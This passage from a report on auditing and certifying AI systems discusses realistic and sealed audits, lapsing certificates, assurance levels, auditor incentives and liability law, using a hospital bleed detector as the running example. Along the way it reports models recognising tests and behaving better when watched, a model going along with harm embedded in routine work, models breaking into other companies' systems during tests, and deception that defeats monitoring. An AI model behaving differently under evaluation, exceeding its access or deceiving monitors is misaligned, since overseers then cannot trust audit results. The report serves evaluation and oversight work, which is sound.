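The audits improved for every model but remained easy to recognise as audits. The method also takes a lot of computing. With a similar amount, Ahlqvist and colleagues could run an ordinary audit for 235 turns instead of 30. The longer audits turned up more worrying behaviour but were less realistic, so an auditor with a fixed computing budget has to choose between longer audits and more realistic ones.

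More realistic audits also drifted from their purpose. The audits of GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well an audit kept to its instructions. The drift was smaller for the other models. When GPT-5.5 acted as critic, it took the audit's goal into account in only about 9% of its comments, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The best reason to make audits realistic is that realistic and ordinary audits found different behavior. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but often went along with harm embedded in routine work in the realistic ones. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behavior in the realistic audits, partly because they lacked the dramatic situations that had triggered it. An unrealistic audit can therefore lead users to rely on a system too much or too little. However, the realistic audits also posed subtler problems, so these results do not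 show how much of the difference came from models recognizing that they were being tested.

For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. This alone raised the realism figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but the figure was no more than 3% for the other four models. Adding critique refinement brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. All the realism figures are based on AI models' judgements, which nobody has checked against human judgements.

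Auditors can also start from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model responds at points taken from past user conversations, with identifying details removed. Recognition rates in this test came close to those on real traffic. Auditors need access to users' data to run such a test, and past conversations may not include the ways people will use a new model.

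### Sealed audits

deVadoss proposes to stop separating the test from real use at all. In a sealed audit, the auditor secretly selects cases from the system's ordinary work and judges them afterwards. For a bleed detector, it could run as follows:

1. Before the next 20,000 scans arrive, the auditor draws 400 positions at random, such as the 17th scan and the 112th.
2. The auditor publishes a digital fingerprint of the list. Nobody can work out the list from the fingerprint, but any later change to the list would produce a different one.
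3. The software and the radiologists handle all 20,000 scans as usual.
4. An independent panel establishes the right answer for the 400 selected scans and counts the software's errors.
5. The auditor publishes the list, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

The software cannot behave better on the audited scans, because nothing distinguishes them from the rest when it reads them. The supplier cannot prepare for them, and the auditor cannot replace a scan the software misread with an easier one. The sample also has the hospital's own mix of cases, so the audit directly estimates actual performance there.

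deVadoss calculates what sealing is worth for a system that fails in 6% of cases, using the same audit as before (400 cases and a 5% limit). The system recognises a share d of the test cases and fails less often on those by a proportion ε, so its failure rate in an ordinary test is

6% × (1 − d × ε)

With ε at 60%, the chance of a wrong certificate rises steeply with recognition:

| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate in the test | Chance that the auditor certifies the system |
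|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| 75% | 3.3% | 33.0% |
| All | 2.4% | 74.3% |

With a sealed audit, the chance of a wrong certificate is 0.2% however good the system is at recognising tests, because there is no separate test to recognise. All these figures were calculated from a formula rather than observed in real audits, and the 60% is an assumption. A system that recognised every test but behaved no differently (ε = 0) would also have a 0.2% chance of a wrong certificate in an ordinary audit, so the missing estimate for Mythos 5.2 matters.

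Sealing has practical difficulties. Someone has to determine the right answer for each selected case without the system being able to detect the check at the time. That is feasible for scans, where a panel can wait for follow-up images, but harder for advice whose results nobody records. The panel also has to be independent, because a company that controls the judging can corrupt the audit even if the selection stays secret.

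A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. At the Danish hospital, where 7.5% of scans showed a bleed, a sample of 400 scans would include about 30 with bleeds. If the software caught 27 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. To narrow that range, the auditor would need a much larger sample or extra scans with bleeds, selected once the final reports were available.

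A sealed audit can begin only once the system is handling real cases, so it cannot support the first decision to use it. A hospital can reduce the danger by running a bleed detector without showing anyone its output. This does not work for an AI agent that sends messages or changes records, because its errors take effect before the panel sees them. Such systems still need tests before release that are as realistic as the auditor can make them.

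### An honest mix of cases

A supplier that sells to hundreds of hospitals may want one certificate for all of them. The auditor then has to test the system on a specified mix of cases, and the supplier has an incentive to specify an easy mix.

deVadoss would charge applicants a penalty based on how far the stated mix turns out to be from the real one. For each kind of case, the regulator takes the difference between the stated and the actual share and squares it, then adds up the squares and multiplies the total by a weight λ. Suppose an applicant declares 90% routine and 10% hard cases, and the real mix is 60% and 40%. The sum is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With λ at ten times the value of the certificate, the misstatement costs the applicant 1.8 times what the certificate is worth.

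In a simulation of 500 deployments, 421 had a true failure rate above the limit. Without a penalty, applicants who declared whatever suited them best got a certificate for these deployments about 46% of the time. When the penalty parameter λ was ten times the certificate's value, this fell to 0.2%, the same as with honest declarations.

The penalty does not make everyone honest. A very small misstatement may slightly improve the chance of passing while incurring almost no penalty, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. The penalty does limit how much extra failure a false declaration can hide. To apply it, someone outside the company must be able to see the real mix of cases, for example from a cloud provider's logs. It can also be unfair to an applicant whose system changes which cases it receives.

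### Certificates that lapse

Even a sealed audit with an honest mix of cases describes only the period when it took place. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a conclusion about a leading AI company's systems may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For a bleed detector, the assumptions might include the software version, the alert setting and the scanner model.

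Auditors would match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. They would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change from day to day, such as a system's settings.

An aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate remains in effect only while the owner has the required maintenance done. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies a similar idea to a car's automatic emergency brakes. An authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must handle. The developer then tests the system against both and receives a certificate with a defined scope and a trigger for recertification.

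A gradual decline in performance is harder to detect than a change of version. deVadoss simulated a monitor that tracks a system's failures and withdraws the system when they become too frequent. Halfway through 2,000 cases, the system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 8% or 20%. After the rise to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, on average after 55 more cases. After the rise to 8%, it raised one in only 45% of runs, on average after 490 more cases. A certificate that depends on such a monitor can stay valid for a long time after the system's failure rate has quadrupled.

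The simulation also assumes that the monitor learns at once whether each answer was right. In a hospital where that takes weeks, the delays would be longer.

Withdrawing a system also burdens the staff who must take over its work. Suppose the system now fails in 8% of cases and the staff who replace it fail in 1%. Withdrawal prevents 0.07 failures per case, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of the extra work on each case is less than 0.07 times the harm of a failure. That will usually be true for missed bleeds, but may not be for sorting routine correspondence. A regulator that counts only the system's failures will always favour withdrawal, even where it causes harmful under-reliance.

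Users also need to be told when a system's certificate lapses. If the seal stays on the startup screen, radiologists will rely on the software as before. The software could check the certificate's status each time it starts and remove the seal if the certificate has lapsed, although the supplier would have to accept a feature that reveals the lapse to users.

### How sure the auditor is

Auditors can be more or less certain that their findings are right. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems:

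| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system from outside, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, internal documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
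| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus checks of hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by the middle of that year, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

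An audit's level describes confidence in the finding, not the quality of the system. A thorough level 3 audit can establish that a product is poor, and a level 1 audit can correctly report excellent results. If companies print the level on a seal, users may well think a "level 3" product is better than a "level 1" product. The level should appear next to the performance figure to show how far to trust it.

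The scheme also covers safety and security across a whole company, such as whether its models can help with cyberattacks. Few suppliers of hospital software could afford even the lowest level at these prices, but suppliers could still adopt the scheme's practice of stating what an audit could not have detected. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitably limited conclusion, in which auditors report that they had outside access for three weeks and in that time found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

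### Error budgets for repeated tests

If every update ends a certificate, suppliers will reapply repeatedly. An error budget limits the chance of wrong certificates over the whole series of tests rather than for each test separately.

deVadoss's simulation of 24 applications compares repeating the same test with two other methods. Acceptable versions in it fail in 2% of cases. With halving, the auditor halves the permitted risk of error at every test, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Alpha-investing treats the permitted risk like money in an account. Every test costs something, a refusal costs more, and each certificate the auditor issues earns some back.

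| Method | Series with at least one wrong certificate | Wrong certificates among those issued (approximately) | Acceptable versions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk each time | 23.1% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21.1% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92.1% |

Halving almost eliminates wrong certificates but leaves nearly four-fifths of the good versions uncertified. By the last few tests, a system must get all 400 cases right to pass, and one that fails in 2% of cases has about a 0.03% chance of doing so. Users who avoid uncertified versions would give up a lot of good software.

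Alpha-investing did slightly worse in this simulation than repeating the same test, on all three measures, but its guarantee holds in worse conditions. If nearly all versions were unacceptable, an auditor who repeated the same test would eventually issue certificates that were mostly wrong. With alpha-investing, the refusals would use up the account and the auditor would stop issuing certificates.

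A user deciding whether to rely on a certified product needs to know the share of issued certificates that are wrong, shown in the middle column. The regulator cares more about whether any wrong certificate occurred in a series of 24. An authority has to choose which of the two to control and apply the error budget to the whole company. Otherwise a company can rename its product after each refusal and start with a new budget.

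### Guarantees for small groups

Certifying a system for a small group takes a very large audit, because a random sample contains so few cases from the group.

With no failures at all, 72 cases are enough to show at 97.5% confidence that the failure rate in a group is below 5%. But a system that fails in 2% of cases will usually fail at least once in 72. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, deVadoss calculates that the auditor needs 312 cases from the group. If the auditor samples all cases at random and the group makes up a share m of them, the audit needs about 312 / m cases in total:

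| Group's share of all cases | Cases in the whole audit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,560 |
| 10% | 3,120 |
| 5% | 6,240 |
| 2% | 15,600 |
| 1% | 31,200 |

If a group makes up 1% of cases, the audit has to be 100 times as large as the sample needed from that group. An ordinary audit of 400 cases includes about 40 from a group that makes up 10%, which is too few to certify performance for that group even if the system gets all 40 right.

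If auditors can identify members of the group in advance, they can select those cases and avoid judging most of the 31,200. Age is in the patient's record, so an auditor can pick out 312 scans of people over 90. But if the group makes up 1% of scans, a hospital with 20,000 scans will have only 200 from it. For groups this rare, several hospitals would need to pool their cases, which reintroduces differences in scanners and patients. Small bleeds are harder to select than age groups because an expert has to find them first.

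An audit needs still more cases as the number of groups grows. If an auditor tests 20 groups with a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing each one, the chance that at least one unacceptable group passes can reach about 40%. Keeping the total risk at 2.5% means allowing each group a risk of 0.125%, which requires more cases from every group. The auditor also has to name the groups before seeing results, or a supplier can define them so that the cases the system handles poorly are spread thinly across them. A certificate without group-level results should state that its figure is only an average.

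### Testing people and software together

Even a detailed performance figure for the software leaves out what radiologists do with it. Vadlamani and colleagues list six kinds of audit that should continue after release. One examines how people and AI interact, but they find no good benchmarks for it and no obvious place to start.

A hospital could start with a local acceptance test, checking a product on its own cases before committing to it. It would first run the software on consecutive scans without showing radiologists the output, as the Geneva researchers did, and count errors by kind of case. It would set the pass mark beforehand, for example at most 11 errors in 400. This protects patients and shows whether the certified figure applies locally, but it does not test how radiologists use the software.

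In a second stage, each radiologist would record a reading, see the software's output and then record a final reading. The gain from using the software is

(readings changed from wrong to right − readings changed from right to wrong) / all readings

Readings that stay the same do not affect the comparison, so the panel only has to establish the right answer where a reading changed. If 40 of 1,000 readings change, the panel judges only those 40 scans. At least 27 of the changes would have to be improvements for the hospital to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the software helps. To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the panel would also have to judge the disagreements in which the radiologist did not change the reading.

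This test is also not fully realistic. Radiologists who must write down a first reading may look more carefully than they do on an ordinary night, when the alert is already on the screen, and they know their performance is being measured. A hospital could instead switch the software on for some weeks and off for others, chosen at random, and compare the final reports. This is closer to normal work and can also measure reporting time, but every scan needs a reliable reference diagnosis, and a small benefit may take thousands of scans to detect.

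Either test goes out of date when the system is updated. Running a new version silently beside the old one would show whether it is worse on any kind of scan before anyone relies on it. Hospitals would have to insist on this option when they buy a system, since the Danish researchers found that their product did not allow two versions to run at once.

Some certifiers already adapt their criteria to the setting where a system is used. In *Context-specific certification of AI systems*, Brogle, Kallina and colleagues (2025) propose that an outside body certify individual systems, and they describe a pilot in the financial industry. They offer this as an interim measure until legislation catches up with the technology.

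RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes what is probably the same pilot from the certifier's side. ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta, Canada, had built a system that suggests to staff which subject to raise next with a customer. The institute first studied the system's possible effects and adapted its questions to that use. The bank answered them and supplied documents, and a technical partner helped test some of the safeguards. The institute then scored the material and issued a provisional certificate.

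Adapting the questions makes the assessor more likely to look for the right problems. A bank's suggestions can be unsuitable for a customer in ways a general checklist would miss. But the institute based its score on the bank's answers and documents, and its account does not include how often the suggestions were good or whether staff did better with them. The bank was also a member of the institute and had developed its AI practices with the institute's support. The pilot shows that context-specific certification is feasible, but provides no evidence that it predicts performance in use.

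*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a framework combining interviews with a scale for how mature an organisation's practices are. The researchers tried it on two systems and revised it after the first. One system was out of service and the other was still in testing, so they could not compare either assessment with performance in current use.

### A specimen certificate

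A certificate that lets users match their reliance to a product's performance could fit on one page. The specimen below is for an imaginary bleed detector and uses invented figures. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last column rates the evidence that each field would help people rely on the product appropriately, based on the experiments with stated accuracy, confidence scores and warnings.

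| Field | Specimen entry | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version | Version 4.2, standard alert setting | None |
| Cases covered | Emergency head scans of adults at six hospitals; no children and no patients with recent brain surgery | None |
| Accuracy by kind of case | Large bleeds: caught 192 of 200, or 96% (92–98%). Small bleeds: caught 150 of 200, or 75% (68–81%). Scans without a bleed: passed 1,900 of 2,000, or 95% (94–96%) | Partial: accuracy scores helped people choose better systems, but nobody tested figures by kind of case or ranges |
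| Known weak spots | Misses about one small bleed in four; calcium deposits often cause false alarms | Indirect: general warnings did not reliably help, and nobody tested specific ones |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 or after 20,000 scans, and at once if the version, alert setting or scanner model changes | None: interviews show only that people want regular rechecks |

The accuracy field has the best support. The partial disclosure in Erlei and colleagues' market and the experiment with city photographs both suggest that users benefit from information that separates good advice from bad. Accuracy figures for each kind of case should do this too, but participants in those studies saw a single score for each system or answer, not a table they had to apply themselves.

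The weak spots repeat part of the accuracy field because a radiologist at work will not look up a table. The software could show the relevant weak spot next to a scan. After a clear result, for instance, it could remind the radiologist that it is weak at detecting small bleeds. Radiologists might soon ignore the reminder if it appeared on every clear scan.

A valid claim needs the other three fields (the version, the patients and the expiry date) because without them a reader cannot tell whether the accuracy figures apply. That reasoning does not show that anyone will read these fields or stop relying on the product when the certificate lapses.

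The accuracy field would also be the hardest to fill in. Suppose that 7.5% of scans show a bleed, as at the Danish hospital, and that 30% of bleeds are large, as Chavoshi and colleagues' figures imply. Finding 200 large bleeds would then take about 8,900 scans, or more than two and a half years at that hospital. The product would probably have changed versions by then, which is why the specimen pools six hospitals.

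Researchers could test the certificate's fields with methods they already use. They could give some radiologists the full certificate and others a copy with one field missing, and record each radiologist's reading before and after seeing the software's output. If the weak-spots field is useful, radiologists who see it would more often keep their own correct reading when the software misses a small bleed (higher relative self-reliance). On other scans, they would be no less likely to correct their own mistakes when the software is right (relative AI reliance). To test the expiry field, researchers could let the certificate lapse halfway through the study, make the software worse at the same time, and see whether any radiologists start checking its output more closely.

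## Auditors' incentives, liability and legal duties

An audit that pools scans from six hospitals is expensive, and the supplier usually pays for it. The supplier wants a good result, and the auditor wants to be hired again. A certificate can also have legal effects, such as making an injured patient's claim harder to win. Suppliers and hospitals may therefore value the certificate even if its figures are wrong.

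### Why a supplier would pay

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a "market for lemons" can drive out good products. Suppose a good bleed detector is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its maker $80,000 to provide, while a poor one is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. If half the detectors are good and hospitals cannot tell which, they will pay at most $70,000. Makers of good detectors lose money at that price and leave the market. A trustworthy certificate costing $10,000 would bring them back, because they could then charge up to $100,000. But if a lenient auditor sells the same certificate to makers of poor detectors, hospitals again cannot tell which detectors are good.

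*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, argues that AI has this problem. In a survey it cites, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs, a disadvantage that companies can avoid by saying little.

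The paper proposes independent certification based on outcomes, meaning a system's effects on people once it is in use. An entry-level certificate would rely on evidence that many companies already collect, and higher levels would require stronger proof of benefit. None of the ten existing schemes and rules that Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed requires such proof.

They gave only one of the ten, the Digital Trust Label, a top score for the signal it sends to buyers. The same label raised trust by nine points in the Swiss survey, although it carries no accuracy figure. A certificate can evidently influence a market even if it doesn't show how often a product is wrong.

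Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw partly on LEED, a rating system for green buildings that gives partial credit across several criteria. A similar scheme for bleed detectors would need a minimum standard for accuracy, so that good documentation could not make up for missed bleeds. The researchers also accept that buyers may ignore certificates and choose by price or brand, so they want purchasing rules and insurance prices to take certificates into account.

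### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the state a larger role. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome. Each car company has to hire one but may switch. The government keeps measuring the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the same safety standard to keep their licences.

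The choice of audit method affects how well a certificate reflects performance in use. In Hadfield and Clark's example, some private regulators of facial recognition audit the training data, some run statistical tests on samples from systems in operation, and one uses panels of people to judge test cases. Each country decides which methods to accept. Of these methods, the statistical tests come closest to measuring actual performance.

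Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a version with "independent verification organisations". Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and voluntary for injuries and property damage. Companies would volunteer to gain a market advantage, access to insurance and legal clarity. An earlier version, California's SB 813, included liability protection for companies that complied, according to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers and requires an evaluation of it.

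*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues for outside verifiers, citing incidents in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests. The public knows about these incidents only because the AI companies disclosed them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, and Hadfield expect verification to become a normal sign of credibility, as financial audits did.

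### The objection from credit ratings

Finance also provides the main argument against the proposal. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy researcher Keller Scholl recounts that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the top grade lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price.

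A verifier profits from leniency when

fees kept by being lenient > chance of losing the licence × value of the licence

If a client pays a verifier $500,000 a year and the verifier's licence is worth $10 million, the verifier profits from leniency unless leniency creates at least a 5% chance each year of losing the licence.

Shopping around for an auditor helps a developer even when every auditor is honest. If each of five independent auditors has a 2.5% chance of passing an unacceptable system by luck, a developer who can try all five has about a 12% chance of getting a certificate. A public record of every attempt would let buyers see the refusals.

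A government could also assign verifiers to clients at random. Scholl points out that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The government could restore some of that competition by assigning more clients to verifiers whose earlier figures had best matched performance in use.

Hadfield and Clark reply that rating agencies failed because the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally supervised them. In a regulatory market, the government would check results and could revoke verifiers' licences, and verifiers would have a reason to expose rivals who cheated. Supervising five or ten verifiers might also be easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies. Hadfield and Clark concede that all of this requires money, expertise and political will. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because its fatal crashes followed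 years of underfunded government oversight.

Their reply is convincing where errors are common enough to count. A government that sampled a few thousand scans could discover within months that a verifier had passed poor bleed detectors. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Even if 30 AI models ran for ten years without one, that would rule out only rates above about 1% per model per year. A lenient verifier could therefore have the same clean record as a strict one for decades. This makes Scholl's objection strongest for catastrophic risks, where Fathom wants verification to be mandatory. Fathom writes that a competitive market fits the voluntary part of its scheme more naturally.

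The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses some of these conflicts. It would require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would still choose the auditor and could choose a different one the following year.

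The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the head of Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a June draft of the bill would have shielded verifiers from liability. Hadfield and Clark identify this kind of protection as one reason the rating agencies failed. The summary of the July version does not mention a liability shield.

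The bill is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its verification rules concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could pass every check even if a product built on its model were wrong in 10% of ordinary cases.

### Verified claims that mislead

An independent and honest verifier can still confirm a misleading claim. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, examine cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI systems to which outsiders have only limited access. The designers of these methods have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that these simplifications contain systematic fallacies, which dishonest developers can exploit. Verification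 may then lead people to trust the process more than they should, and so undermine accountability.

A sealed audit's digital fingerprint proves that nobody changed the list of selected scans, but not that the auditor selected from all of the hospital's scans. If the supplier's log leaves out scans that the software failed to process, the audit could correctly verify a sensitivity of 90% on the logged scans even though the software catches only 85% of all the hospital's bleeds.

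Paying for verification can make this problem worse, because a supplier will prefer to buy proof of the claims that are cheapest to prove. Paris and colleagues still see a use for verification, and want researchers to develop technical and non-technical methods together. In the example, an auditor could visit the hospital and ask which scans never reached the software, which the fingerprint cannot reveal.

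### What liability protection does to reliance

*H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly in December 2025, would have courts presume that a defendant is not liable for an injury or property damage caused by an AI system if a licensed organisation had verified the system for the risk that caused the harm. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission notes that this would protect deployers as well as developers, and that verification would be voluntary.

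An injured person could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally use. The evidence would have to show that the defendant caused the injury through conduct listed in the bill. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, and failing to tell the verifier about newly identified risks, but not ordinary carelessness.

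This could make it cheaper for a hospital to follow a certificate that its own records contradict. Take the earlier hospital, where software with a certified error rate of 3.8% made more errors than the radiologists. Suppose that every error would normally cost the hospital the same amount in compensation, and that the presumption defeats 40% of claims over the software's errors:

| Policy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the hospital pays for |
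|---|---|---|
| Follow the radiologists | 70 | 70 |
| Follow the verified software | 92 | 92 × 0.6 = 55 |

Patients would suffer 22 more errors, but the hospital would pay for 15 fewer. Following the software would cost the hospital less if the presumption defeated more than 24% of these claims.

Protection can also correct under-reliance. At a hospital where the software actually errs in 3.8% of cases, following it would prevent 32 errors per 1,000 cases. But if courts awarded twice as much for a software error as for a radiologist's, the hospital would pay the equivalent of 76 radiologist errors per 1,000 cases for following the software and 70 for ignoring it. It would then save money by ignoring the software, even though the software makes fewer errors. Protection that defeated a quarter of the claims over software errors would reduce the 76 to 57 and remove that incentive.

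It is unclear how far the Ohio presumption would cover a radiologist who accepts a wrong result. The presumption applies to injuries "caused by" an AI system, and a patient could argue that the radiologist's decision caused the harm. A hospital that knew of the 9.2% error rate and hid it from the verifier might also lose the presumption's protection.

That exception could discourage hospitals from counting the software's errors, because a hospital that counts them may find something it has to disclose. Hospitals need those records to decide how far to rely on the software. Legislators could avoid this problem by protecting only deployers that check performance on their own cases, and by ending the protection when the results are clearly worse than the certified performance.

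According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the state's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent. The attorney general could let the verifier fix the problem first. Every bleed detector misses some bleeds, so a strict reading would put the licence at risk after one serious miss. Verifiers might respond by refusing to verify medical software or by playing down reports of harm.

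### Whether following a certificate is reasonable care

Without a special statute, a patient who sues a hospital for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that a developer facing a negligence claim is in a much stronger position if a licensed organisation has verified its system. They describe the rule in the Ohio bill as a presumption of reasonable care, but the bill's wording, a presumption "against liability", is broader and might also cover claims that do not depend on whether the defendant was careful.

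American negligence law gives a deployer less protection than the Ohio bill would. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, states that a court can find someone negligent despite compliance with a statute or regulation if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court was not persuaded by the argument that most other tugs had none.

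By the same reasoning, a certificate would be good evidence that a hospital took care if it had just bought the software and had no record of its own, but weaker evidence if the hospital's own count showed that the software made more errors than its radiologists. Neither authority deals with AI certificates, so a court could weigh a certificate differently.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Older papers, including the one by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, give the previous date of August 2026. The Act covers medical software through medical-device law, on a separate timetable.

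| Duty | What the Act requires | Does it address performance in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | The provider states the system's accuracy in the instructions, with known circumstances that could change it | Partly: users learn what to expect, but the figure comes from testing |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider enables people to question and override the output, and the deployer assigns competent staff | Indirectly: it concerns how people use the output |
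| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The provider shows before sale that the system meets the requirements, and again after a substantial modification | No |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Yes |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | The deployer monitors the system according to the instructions and reports serious incidents | Partly: the Act sets no general duty to count errors |

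The declared accuracy is a form of certified performance. The Act does not set a minimum number of test cases for measuring it or require the provider to test on each deployer's mix of cases. But the provider must list circumstances that affect accuracy, and this list could resemble the "known weak spots" on the specimen certificate. A bank could learn from it, for example, that a credit-scoring system is less accurate for people with short credit histories.

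For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The provider usually chooses and pays this body, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. However, the provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body, and notified bodies must inform each other of certificates they refuse. These rules make it hard to keep applying until a body approves the system, although a provider can still start with the one it expects to be most lenient.

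The AI Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a bank, rather than the developer of its software, decides how many applications each employee has to check in an hour. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it, and suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to research on how people work with AI.

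The experiments with warnings support their criticism, since telling people to be cautious did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. The clause also mentions only over-reliance. An employee who habitually overrides correct output costs the bank or its customers money too, and awareness of automation bias would not help with that.

Monitoring after sale is the duty most likely to reveal a performance gap, but deployers hold much of the information this requires. The provider of a hiring system cannot tell how well rejected candidates would have done the job, and employers rarely find out either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that enforcement and incident databases for AI still lag behind those for aircraft and medicines.

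### Audit rules in Illinois and India

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which from 2028 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The law covers the safety of these developers' models, not the accuracy of products that other companies build on them, so an audit would not measure how many bleeds a hospital's software misses. The summary of the federal FRONTIER Act lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill aims to override, so Congress could replace the Illinois audits before they begin.

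India's guidelines cover a wider range of systems. CERT-In, the government's computer-security agency, issued them on 4 November 2026 for AI used by public bodies and private companies. Cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee writes in The Quint that organisations score each system on eight factors, including possible damage, autonomy and scale. A low-risk system may need only a self-assessment. Higher-risk systems need an audit by a CERT-In-approved firm every year, or every six months where the risk warrants it. Critical systems also need continuous monitoring and simulated attacks.

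If an auditor rates a system's risk higher than its owner did, the auditor's rating stands. But a system that its owner rates as low-risk may never reach an outside auditor, so an owner can avoid the audit by understating the risk. Bhattacharjee suggests that CERT-In publish examples for each sector and check a sample of the low ratings.

The guidelines only partly cover how AI systems perform in use. They deal mainly with security, continuous monitoring applies only to critical systems, and an ordinary AI error does not automatically have to be reported. A bank's system could therefore pass its yearly audit while wrongly rejecting more and more loan applicants. The guidelines also set no start date or penalty. An earlier CERT-In rule required organisations to report security incidents within six hours, and in its first months only 15 entities were known to have met the deadline.
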